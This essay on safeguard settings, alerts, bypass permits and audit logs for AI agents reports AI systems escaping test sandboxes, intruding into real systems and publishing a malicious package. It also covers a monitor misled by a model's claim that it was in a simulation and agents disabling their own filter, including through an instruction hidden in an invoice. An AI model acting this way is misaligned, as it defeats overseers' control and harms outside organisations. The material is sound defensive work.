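The invoice company can write its four self-tests by hand, but a large program may have hundreds of settings, many of which matter only after something has gone wrong. Xu, Jin and colleagues measured how often such settings go unchecked at startup and built a tool called PCheck to generate the missing checks.

PCheck analyses a program's source code to find the instructions that will eventually use a setting, and copies them into a small checker that runs at startup. Some of these instructions could have side effects, such as overwriting a file, so PCheck leaves them out or replaces them with harmless ones, such as a test of whether the file exists and is writable. If the checker runs into an error, the program reports the setting before it begins work.

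PCheck's checkers detected more than 75% of the real hidden errors that Xu and colleagues tested them on, including 37 that nobody had exposed before, and they raised few false alarms. PCheck detected 31% more errors than existing tools did.

These checks help when a safeguard would fail because a value is unusable. If the action filter reads its list of forbidden actions from a file and someone mistypes the path, a generated checker could report the missing file at startup instead of when the system first attempts a forbidden action. The checker would still accept `human_approval: off`, because that is a valid value.

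### Drones that refuse to arm

ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones and other vehicles, runs a series of startup checks before it lets a pilot *arm* a drone, which the pilot must do before the motors can turn. These pre-arm checks cover, for example, the compass calibration, the satellite position and the battery. If one fails, the drone stays disarmed, and the pilot's ground station shows a message that begins with "PreArm:" and gives the reason. The message repeats about every 30 seconds until someone fixes the problem.

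ArduPilot lets pilots switch off its arming checks. In many versions, the parameter ARMING_CHECK selects which checks run, and a value of 0 disables nearly all of them. A disabled check produces no message, so the pilot may get no warning of a badly calibrated compass. Each time the drone arms, ArduPilot records in the flight log which checks were enabled and whether the pilot forced it to arm.

The invoice company needs the same record for its self-tests. An engineer restoring a server in an emergency can be allowed to skip them, but the log should then record the engineer's name and the skipped tests. The permission can also expire at the next start, as "ESC Off" does in a car.

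ArduPilot can be strict because the drone is still on the ground, where a wrong refusal only delays the flight. Cutting the motors in flight over the same doubtful compass reading would be far more dangerous. Refusing to start is similarly safe for a server that has not yet accepted any invoices.

### When refusing to start costs too much

Refusing to start still takes a machine out of service. Suppose the company restarts each of its eight servers once a week, or 416 times a year in total, and the self-test wrongly fails once in every 100 starts. That would cause about four false alarms a year, each leaving the other seven servers running.

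A failure with a shared cause is more serious. If the mailbox that receives the monitor's reports is full, every server that restarts will fail the same test. After a power cut, all eight would stay off, and an engineer under pressure might delete the test.

If a self-test fails, the server can still start in a restricted mode in which agents read and sort invoices but can't pay them. The restriction must not depend on the safeguard that has just failed. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the bank password on a separate machine that releases it only to servers that have passed their self-tests. A false alarm then delays payments by some hours while the rest of the work continues.

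This arrangement also helps protect against a program that reports incorrectly about itself. The separate machine, rather than the server, can run the tests and compare the server's hash with the approved one.

### How long a result stays valid

Passing a self-test shows only that a system met the test's conditions when it ran. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied the environment with software packages. A connection test at the start would probably have passed, because the models had not yet created the way out. In Anthropic's January incident, the model itself made its target unreachable, so a check beforehand could have found nothing wrong with the exercise.

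The outside world can also change after an exercise is written. Irregular points out that someone may later register a domain that matches an invented company, so it plans to recheck names before each run. Woodward notes that rechecking helps only if the real domain appeared after the exercise was written. Irregular also attributes the match to human error, in which case the fix would have been a more careful search at the start.

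For a server, the delay depends on how often it restarts. If a safeguard fails at a random moment and the server restarts every *T* days, the next self-test comes after *T*/2 days on average. With weekly restarts, a fault on one server goes undetected for an average of three and a half days. The expired password affects all eight servers, so the first one to restart will detect it. If the company spreads its restarts evenly over the week, one server restarts every 21 hours, and the average delay falls to about ten and a half hours. Servers that go five months without a restart run no startup self-tests in that time, so the company would have to repeat the tests on a schedule.

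Even frequent tests don't help when the dangerous setting is the intended one. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an evaluation. The evaluators had deliberately given it internet access, so the declared configuration matched the effective one.

### The seven faults at startup

The table assumes that each server compares its hash with the approved one and runs all four self-tests.

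| Fault | Declared mode | Effective configuration and hash | Self-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open edit | Shows `log_only` | Shows `log_only`, but the hash matches because reviewers approved the change | Fails, because the filter lets the test action through |
| Indirect change | Looks right | Shows `approval_policy=off`, but the hash matches if the pipeline approved it | Fails, because the test payment goes out |
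| Unreviewed change | Shows `network=open` on server 5 | The hash differs on server 5 from the next start | Fails on server 5 at the next start |
| Partial rollout | Looks right | The hash differs on server 8, or is missing | Fails on server 8, if the old version can run the test |
| False declaration | Looks right | Looks right, and the hash matches | Fails if the monitor's password has already expired |
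| Forgotten bypass | Shows `human_approval=off` | Shows the same, and the hash matches | Fails at every start, unless the team disabled the test for the database move |
| Approved mistake | Shows `human_approval=off` | Shows the same, and the hash matches | Passes once the team has removed the test, unless another test covers forty small payments |

If the eight servers restarted weekly, the forgotten bypass would add more than 170 lines containing `human_approval=off` to their logs over five months, but engineers seldom read the log of a server that started normally. The startup program could instead send the safety team a short list of the safeguards that are off, with the date each exception was due to end.

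## When should a change in a running system raise an alert?

A list of settings sent when a server starts is out of date as soon as someone changes a setting on the running machine. Suppose the operator sets `network: open` on server 5, and the agent program loads the new value without a restart. The next startup check may be a week away. An *alert*, a message sent so that a person will look at something now, can come much sooner, but someone has to decide what triggers it. An *event alert* fires when a setting changes, while a *state alert* fires as long as a setting has a value it should not have.

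### Two rules for the same setting

An event alert requires a report of each change as it happens. The operating system can send one for every write to the settings file, or the agent program can send one each time it loads new values. For a state alert, a program instead reads the current values at fixed intervals and compares them with a *baseline*, the values the company has approved for normal production.

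```
event alert
    when a setting changes on any server:
        if the new value is less strict than the old one:
            alert(server, setting, old value, new value)

state alert
    every hour, for every server and every setting:
        if the value differs from the baseline
           and no valid exception covers it:
            alert(server, setting, value)
```

Both rules catch the operator's change on server 5. They differ on the forgotten bypass, where the exception for the database move expires on Monday, March 9, 2026.

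| Date | What happens | Event alert | State alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, March 7 | The team sets `human_approval: off` | Fires; the engineer on duty sees an approved change and closes it | Silent, because the exception is valid |
| Monday, March 9 | The exception expires, and nobody restores the setting | Silent, because nothing has changed | Fires at the next comparison |
| Tuesday, March 10 | Payments still go out without confirmation | Silent | Still firing |
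| August 9 | The same | Silent | Still firing, if nobody has acted |

The engineer who closes the alert on Saturday is right to do so, because the bypass is legitimate then. The bypass becomes dangerous on Monday, even though nothing but the date has changed.

The state alert works here only because the company's baseline is its normal production mode rather than the latest approved file. The team made the change through the normal procedure, so the latest approved file contains `human_approval: off`, and a comparison with it would find no difference. The company therefore has to record its normal production mode separately and treat every temporary departure from it as an exception with an end date.

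A *bypass timer* is a simpler state alert. It starts when someone switches off a safeguard and fires after an agreed time unless the safeguard is back on. It needs no baseline, but it covers only the bypasses that somebody registers. The operator on server 5 would have been unlikely to start a timer at two in the morning. An event alert can start one automatically whenever a setting becomes less strict, with a short default limit such as 24 hours.

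### Detection delay, from one hour to 35 days

AWS Config, a monitoring service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks the settings of a customer's cloud resources against rules. AWS's *List of Amazon Config Managed Rules by Trigger Type* describes rules that run after a change, rules that run periodically, and hybrid rules that do both. According to AWS, a change-triggered rule runs when AWS Config delivers its record of the changed resource, so the delay is the time that record takes to arrive. Periodic rules run every 24 hours by default, and AWS's *ConfigRule* also lists intervals of one, three, six and twelve hours.

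The electricity grid has a much longer interval between checks. *CIP-010-5*, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard on configuration changes to the grid's computer systems, requires operators to check the systems with the highest potential impact at least once every 35 days. They must look for unauthorised changes that alter how security controls behave, and investigate any they find. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved this version in March 2026 in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The version in force until then has the same 35-day interval.

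As with the weekly restarts, a periodic check takes half its interval on average to find a lasting fault, but it can miss a brief change entirely. If the operator closes server 5's connection again after 40 minutes, the check detects the open connection only if it runs during those 40 minutes. The chance of that is 40 minutes divided by the interval.

| Interval | Average delay for a lasting fault | Longest delay | Chance of catching a 40-minute change |
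|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (shortest in AWS Config) | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 67% |
| 24 hours (default in AWS Config) | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2.8% |
| 35 days (CIP-010) | 17.5 days | 35 days | 0.08% |

An event alert would catch the 40-minute change. But if the program that collects events is down when the operator makes the change, the event is lost, whereas a state check runs again at the next interval. This is a good reason to use both, as the hybrid rules do. As with the startup hashes, a server that sends no values has to count as a mismatch.

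Checking every 35 days is the legal minimum, and grid operators may check more often. The requirement applies only "per system capability", so equipment that can't support such monitoring is exempt. FERC addressed concerns about this phrase in its order, because operators could apply the exception themselves.

CIP-010-5 is more demanding about what operators must watch. The list includes the configuration of security logging and alerting, so turning off an alert should itself trigger an investigation. The invoice company's equivalent is a state alert on `monitor: on` that runs on a different machine from the monitor. However, the standard requires operators to look for unauthorised changes. A forgotten bypass began with an authorised change, so a grid company could comply and still leave a safeguard off for months.

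### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault on one server. The fullest public account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which sets out how Knight broke the SEC's rules. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

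The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

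In July 2012, Knight added support for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers reused the flag (an on/off setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that turning the flag on would activate only the new function. From July 27, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed that a server had been missed.

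When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending out orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

The accident involved both an indirect change (the flag's new meaning) and a partial rollout. An event alert on the eighth server would not have fired, because nothing had changed there. A state alert that compared code versions would have detected a difference, provided it was configured with the rollout's expected completion time.

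Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the cause.

After trading began, senior staff saw a large position build up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind at high volume. If the position grew at an even rate, it passed $2 million within about a second.

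A way to halt the system mattered more than an alert, because an alert to a person could not have been fast enough on its own. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute, so if an engineer had taken five minutes to respond, about $50 million would already have been lost. WilmerHale, a law firm that summarised the order for other brokers, lists both automated alerts and a way to halt the system when it behaved abnormally among the missing controls.

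Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

### Would a second technician have saved Knight?

The SEC's order concludes that a simple double-check of the installation or monitoring of the emails "could have" revealed the missed server and averted the losses. John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in running large websites, objects to this kind of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap.

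Allspaw accepts that the SEC did its job of comparing a firm's conduct with the rules, but he denies that the result explains the accident. A statement about what people should have done describes events that did not happen, and it doesn't explain why their actual decisions made sense to them. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw would ask what gave him that confidence, such as a dashboard or a message from the installation tool, because the answer would show what to fix.

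He also suspects that the size of the loss affects the judgement, and asks whether Knight's precautions would look as careless if it had lost $1,000. In his view, people judge whether controls were "appropriate" or "reasonably designed" by the outcome, so Knight's counted as adequate until the day they failed. He argues that people can find missed warnings, such as the 97 emails, after any outage. The order does not show whether Knight had sent such emails before, or whether the recipients had reason to trust them. When a release goes wrong, most engineers would first try removing the newest code.

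A commenter who signs as JC disagreed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders that exceeded a preset limit on the firm's capital. JC argued that nobody needed hindsight to know that a program sending orders to an exchange should have such a limit. Allspaw replied that the rule does not set the thresholds, and that ten firms would give ten different answers about what is appropriate.

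JC has the better argument on the capital limit. The limit was a known requirement before the accident, and it would have worked whatever caused the faulty orders. Allspaw's objection is stronger on the second technician and the emails, which stand out mainly because of what happened next. Another commenter, Richard Cook, added that experiments show hindsight bias persists even when people are warned about it, so a more sympathetic investigation would be biased too.

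Claims that a control would have prevented an accident need to be split into whether it would have detected the problem and whether people would have responded correctly. A version comparison would have shown a difference on Knight's eighth server, because that is what such a comparison checks. It would have prevented the loss only if someone had seen the alert before 9:30, believed it and chosen the right repair. Knight's employees did not read the emails, and their first repair made things worse. Similarly, a connection test would almost certainly have failed in Anthropic's evaluations, but that does not establish that someone would then have stopped them.

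A company can measure how long its engineers take to respond to an alert. Once a quarter, the safety team at the invoice company could leave the old program on a server that handles only test invoices, without warning the engineers on duty, and time how long it takes someone to install the right version.

### Permits, alarms and time limits in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries often have to switch safeguards off. A typical safeguard is a *safety instrumented function*, such as a sensor and a controller that close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* lists the usual reasons for bypassing one, including start-up, maintenance, testing and the replacement of faulty instruments. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, permits bypasses under certain conditions. According to Automation Forum's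 *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, the standard aims for bypasses to be deliberate, visible to the operators, limited in time, and offset by other measures that reduce the risk.

The paperwork for this is a permit. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, quotes the standard's requirement for written procedures on how staff control a bypass and later clear it. A permit for the invoice company's database move could look like this:

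```
safeguard:     human_approval
reason:        test payments during the database move
in its place:  the bank accepts payments to test accounts only
approved by:   safety team
ends:          2026-03-09 09:00
at the end:    restore approval, and alert if that fails
```

The third line states what replaces the safeguard, and the pipeline's exception file has no equivalent. That statement must stay true for the whole period. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), advises staff to re-evaluate a permit that runs over many hours, because plant conditions may have changed and the substitute measures may no longer be valid.

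In a set of plant guidelines, Instrumentation Tools recommends a control room alarm to show when the safety system is bypassed, and a key lock or password on the bypass switches. The alarm matters most at a change of shift, when the people who agreed to the bypass hand over to others.

Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains in a podcast on the standard that nobody can leave a device in bypass forever, so the plant must set a limit. A limit matters because the risk grows with the length of the bypass. If dangerous situations arise at a rate *r* and the safeguard is off for a time *t*, the expected number of unprotected ones is *r* × *t*. Suppose the employees who confirm payments at the invoice company stop one wrong payment a month. During a two-day bypass, the company can expect about 0.07 wrong payments to get through. If the same bypass lasts five months, it can expect five.

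Limits on time out of service vary by safeguard. The guidelines on Instrumentation Tools allow up to 14 days for an instrument that is part of a protective function in the plant's ordinary control system.

When the time limit expires, the system can restore the safeguard automatically or sound another alarm. Automatic restoration is risky if a technician still has the sensor disassembled, because the controller may treat the missing signal as an emergency and shut the plant down. The invoice company can restore human approval automatically, since the worst result is a queue of unconfirmed test payments.

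Someone must also be able to end a bypass when the usual controls fail. Kenexis' *Bypass Safety Instrumented Functions* considers a plant where operators request bypasses from a screen. If the connection between the screen and the safety controller breaks, every active bypass stays active. Many plants therefore have a separate key switch. When the switch is set to ENABLE, the controller accepts bypass requests. Turning it to NORMAL removes all bypasses, even if the connection is down. A company that relies on a software timer needs a similar fallback in case the machine running it crashes.

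Practice often falls short of these rules. In *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, Deshpande, a process safety engineer at Total's US petrochemicals business, explains that plants usually have written bypass procedures, but staff lack ready access to the safety information they need. He adds that operators may not be aware of the risk, and that a culture of maximum production discourages ending a job to restore a safeguard. The timer should be automatic, because an end date on a permit doesn't help if nobody looks at it.

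A key left in the wrong position can also act as a forgotten bypass. In 2017, attackers got malicious code, later named Triton, into a Triconex safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Someone had left the controller's key in the PROGRAM position, which lets the controller accept new logic. An event alert would have fired once, when an engineer turned the key, probably for legitimate work, and then stayed silent while the key remained there. The alarm the manufacturer later recommended for this position is a state alert, so it stays on until someone turns the key back.

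### Who has to answer, and how fast?

Knight's emails went to a group of people who had no instructions to act on them. OpenAI has a stricter rule for alerts on its own models' behaviour, which it described after its models escaped from a test environment in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

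OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it urgently pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI then expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule is useful because it settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. At Knight, the trading program stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt leads to a pause, but the pause depends on people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the run stops if staff can't clear the flag, which sounds more automatic than OpenAI's own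 wording. If both 30-minute periods run out, suspicious activity can also continue for an hour after the system first surfaces it, which is longer than the 45 minutes over which Knight made its losses.

How fast a person has to respond depends on how fast the damage grows. In the invented company, eight servers handle about 333 actions an hour, of which one in 1,000 is forbidden. With the filter off everywhere, one forbidden action gets through about every three hours. The company can therefore give its engineer on duty 30 minutes to restore the filter or point to a valid exception. If the engineer does neither in time, the alert program can signal the machine that holds the bank password to stop releasing it. The alert should also reach someone other than the person who made the change, since the operator on server 5 already knows he opened the connection.

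An alert on a setting requires only a comparison, such as whether `action_filter` equals `enforce`, whereas an alert on behaviour requires judgement. To judge whether a model is attempting unauthorised access, OpenAI needs several layers of detectors and a team of people. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes the equivalent of roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models rather than train them) that it monitors, though the share varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total compute used for monitoring is unknown. An hourly check of four settings on eight servers takes 768 comparisons a day, which requires almost no compute.

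An alert on a setting can also come before any harm. The filter may be off for days before an agent attempts something forbidden, and a behaviour monitor has nothing to detect until then. But a settings alert can't detect a danger that the approved settings allow, such as the forty small payments, which only a monitor that watches payments will find.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. On August 7, after finding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Before the change, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run with tools. A state alert could check such coverage by comparing the lists of running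 and monitored jobs.

### When an agent can edit its own settings

So far a person has made every change, but an agent that can write files may also be able to edit its own settings file. Suppose the filter on server 3 blocks an invoice export. The agent searches for the cause, finds `action_filter: enforce` and changes it to `log_only` without any hostile intent, much as it would create a missing folder. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an invoice that the agent reads, telling it to make the same change.

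Alerts are a poor defence against this. If the program reloads its settings within seconds, the agent could switch the filter off, carry out the export and restore the old value in ten seconds. An hourly comparison would have a 0.3% chance of catching it. An event alert would report the write, but the export would be over before anyone read the message, so the control has to act before the write.

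Some agent products always ask the user before they write to their own settings, even in a mode that approves other file edits automatically. Otherwise, a user who let the agent edit files freely would also be letting it give itself any permission the settings file can grant, and decide which commands need approval. In older versions of Claude Code, for example, a single unnoticed edit to a project's settings file could have put later sessions into `bypassPermissions` mode.

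Asking a person before each edit is not enough if the agent can get the same result another way. It might run a command that rewrites the file, or start a second copy of itself with looser command-line options, which in Codex take priority over the user's settings file. On the invoice company's servers, nobody is at a screen to answer anyway. The company should store the settings under a separate account and give the agents' account read-only access. Any attempt to write to the settings then fails, and the failure can itself raise an alert, since an agent that processes invoices has no reason to change them.

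The separate account also makes the alert easier to interpret. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which coding agents prepare and run scientific computations on shared computers. Users approve actions that change the system's state, and agents run under the user's identity, with no more rights than the user has. These mechanisms worked as designed in case studies drawn from real scientific work. The arrangement ensures that a person is accountable for each action. However, people can normally edit their own agents' settings, so limiting an agent to its user's rights does not stop it from changing its safety settings. If it changes one, the event carries the user's name, and the engineer who receives the alert may mistake the change for an ordinary edit.

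### The seven faults under alerts

The table assumes that both alerts read the effective configuration, including the code version, and that the baseline is the company's normal production mode.

| Fault | Event alert | State alert |
|---|---|---|
| Open edit | Fires within minutes, but the change looks approved | Fires at the next comparison, unless the reviewers also changed the baseline |
| Indirect change | Fires when the new program loads its default; an alert on the settings file alone stays silent | Fires at the next comparison |
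| Unreviewed change | Fires within minutes | Fires at the next comparison, if the change lasts that long |
| Partial rollout | Silent, because nothing changes on the server that misses the update | Fires once the rollout should be complete |
| False declaration | Silent, because a password expires without an edit | Fires only if the check tests whether the monitor's reports arrive |
| Forgotten bypass | Fires at the start, when the bypass is still justified | Fires when the exception or timer runs out |
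| Approved mistake | Fires, and the engineer on duty recognises an approved change | Silent once the team has changed the baseline |

The company can still have an approved mistake reviewed again if it also gives permanent changes an end date. When the team wants to remove human approval permanently, the safety team could approve the change for one year. The state alert would then fire the following spring, and someone would have to justify the change again, this time with a year of payment records against which the justification could be checked.

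## What can an audit log show afterwards?

An *audit log* is a dated record of events that a company keeps so that someone can later find out what happened. If nobody responds to the alert about server 5, the log may be the only evidence that the connection was open. The log doesn't prevent anything, and an entry without the right details is of little use months later.

### One entry for server 5

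Suppose the operator opens the connection at seven minutes past two on a Tuesday in May. A usable entry could look like this:

```
entry:        1048
written:      2026-05-12 02:07:31 UTC
in effect:    2026-05-12 02:07:44 UTC
changed by:   account jmeyer, direct login to server 5
setting:      network
old value:    none
new value:    open
approval:     none
effective:    version=4  action_filter=enforce  network=open
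              human_approval=required  monitor=on
machines:     server 5 (1 of 8)
```

The account name in a log entry identifies a person only if nobody else uses the account. If every operator logs in as `admin`, the entry doesn't show which of them acted. An agent that acts under a user's identity causes a similar problem, so the entry should name both the agent and the user. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a page from the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, reproduces a federal control on this. The control calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action.

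The two times differ because the program needed 13 seconds to load the new value. In a program that reads its settings only at startup, the gap could be weeks. If server 5's clock is three minutes fast, the log may also show the change after a payment that the change made possible. The machine that stores the log gives each entry a number on arrival, which provides a second indication of the order.

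The investigator can see from the old value what to restore. The word `none` after "approval" is better than a blank, which could also mean that the logging program failed to look up the approval. The effective mode has to come from the variables that the safeguards use, for the same reason as in the startup log.

Suppose a second entry shows that the operator closed the connection at 2:47. At its usual rate of 1,000 agent actions a day, server 5 would have handled about 28 in the 40 minutes the connection was open. The investigator can read all 28 instead of searching the company's 8,000 actions for that day.

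The company also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. It could refuse changes that loosen a safeguard until the log works again, while still accepting changes that tighten one. Someone who logs in to the server directly could get around this rule, so the operating system should separately report writes to the settings file.

### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

If the log is a file on server 5, the operator can edit it as easily as the settings. The company can instead send each entry immediately to a separate machine with *append-only* storage, which accepts new entries but offers no way to alter or delete old ones. Someone who later takes over server 5 can stop it from sending more entries but can't change those it has already sent.

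Somebody still administers the separate machine. A *hash chain* makes alterations by that person detectable. The machine computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

```
hash(n) = H( text(n), hash(n-1) )
```

Here *H* is the hash function and *n* is the entry's position in the chain. The example below has three entries, with invented, shortened hashes.

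| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 7: `human_approval` from `required` to `off`, all servers, account akhan | 000000 | 3fa2c1 |
| 2 | May 12, 02:07: `network` from `none` to `open`, server 5, account jmeyer | 3fa2c1 | 8b07e4 |
| 3 | May 12, 02:47: `network` from `open` to `none`, server 5, account jmeyer | 8b07e4 | d95f36 |

In June, an administrator changes the account in entry 2 from jmeyer to akhan. An auditor recomputes the entry's hash from the altered text and the previous entry's hash, 3fa2c1. The result is 61c9aa, but the hash stored for entry 2 is still 8b07e4, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the entry.

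The administrator could replace 8b07e4 with 61c9aa in entry 2. Entry 3 would then contain the wrong previous hash. If the administrator corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 becomes 27d0be, and after one more replacement the whole chain is consistent again. The forgery now shows only if someone else has a copy of the original last hash, d95f36. The company should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its accountants, every day. The copy would also show if recent entries had been deleted, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

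A mismatch doesn't show who altered the entry or what it contained before, so the company needs a backup too. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the machine stored it. If a faulty logging program reports `network=none` while the connection is open, the chain preserves the false value.

The log also cannot show an event that nobody recorded. If server 5 never reports the operator's edit, the next recorded change follows entry 1 and every hash still matches. The company can find some of these gaps by comparing the log with its hourly check of the settings. If the check finds `network: open` on server 5 and the log has no entry for it, the log is missing a change.

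### 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had the records it needed to find its models' intrusions into real systems, and it found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence. But nobody searched those records for intrusions until July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

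To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, its outside investigator, and found the fourth incident among them. That incident had happened in January. Anthropic gives only the months, so the delay was between six and eight months.

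People found the gap while compiling transcripts for someone else. If they had made a complete list of evaluation runs before the first search, they might have found it in July.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of *subagents*, helper agents that a main agent starts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It passed 9.2 million transcripts to a second stage, in which Claude reviewed them:

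```
share escalated = 9.2 million / 481 million ≈ 1.9%, or about 1 in 52
```

The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but the sample is small. A search with a 50% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it ran the search, so they are a weaker test than unfamiliar ones. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of the share of incidents the search finds.

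What a log reveals also depends on how the reviewer interprets it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. One Anthropic model checks them for sabotage and recklessness, and a second stage filters the results. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of those by Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

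In the case of the internal research model, removing the reasoning would instead have hidden the incident from the monitor. The monitor flagged it only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A reviewer should read such records twice, once with the agent's explanations and once without. Claude also did the reading in the second stage of the large search, so a similar mistake there could have hidden an incident.

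A log helps detect a problem only if a person or a program reads it. The first three incidents here took a day to find once someone looked, so almost all of the delay came before anyone looked. Anthropic writes that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs would probably have been the easiest to check, because in an environment that should have no internet access, a single successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever reasoning led to it.

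### Who has to read the log?

Several laws and standards require companies to keep logs, but they differ on whether anyone has to read them.

| Rule | What it requires on record | Duty to look |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events over the lifetime of a high-risk AI system | None in Article 12 itself, which refers to monitoring under other articles |
| UN Regulation 157 | Each switch into or out of automated lane keeping, with the reason | No schedule for reading the recorder, but the manufacturer must monitor incidents and report critical ones |
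| NIST SP 800-53, change control (CM-3) | Decisions on changes and the changes themselves | Yes, the organisation must monitor and review activities connected with changes |
| NIST SP 800-53, audit (AU-12 and AU-6) | Events that the organisation selects | Yes, as often as the organisation decides |

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online copy, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" automatic recording. The logs must help identify risks and *substantial modifications*, meaning changes that the original safety assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's legal compliance or intended purpose. The article does not explicitly require logging a change of safety mode. If the original assessment covered a `log_only` mode, switching to it might not count as a substantial modification, although it could still matter as a source of risk.

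The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The invoice company's agents probably fall under neither annex.

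*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are too narrow for this law when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. At the invoice company, a log could show that an employee confirmed all forty small payments, but not whether she saw them together or one at a time.

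UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's input, while the driver stays ready to take over. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The version published with the 01 series of amendments requires a recorder in every such car, though later supplements have amended the regulation further.

The recorder stores each activation and deactivation, and whether the driver used the button, the steering wheel or a pedal. It also stores each demand that the driver take over, each emergency manoeuvre and each detected collision. Every entry has a timestamp accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version running at the time. If several entries have the same timestamp, the record must show their order.

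Under the regulation, the driver also can't activate the system unless the recorder works. If the recorder stops working during a journey, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over.

Investigators can use the recorded switches to establish whether a person or the automated system was driving at the time of an incident, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* by the British transport consultancy TRL. But the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, rather than to determine liability, according to its minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring requires someone to read the data before an accident, yet the recorder's rules only make the data available, and a manufacturer could learn of many incidents from accident reports instead.

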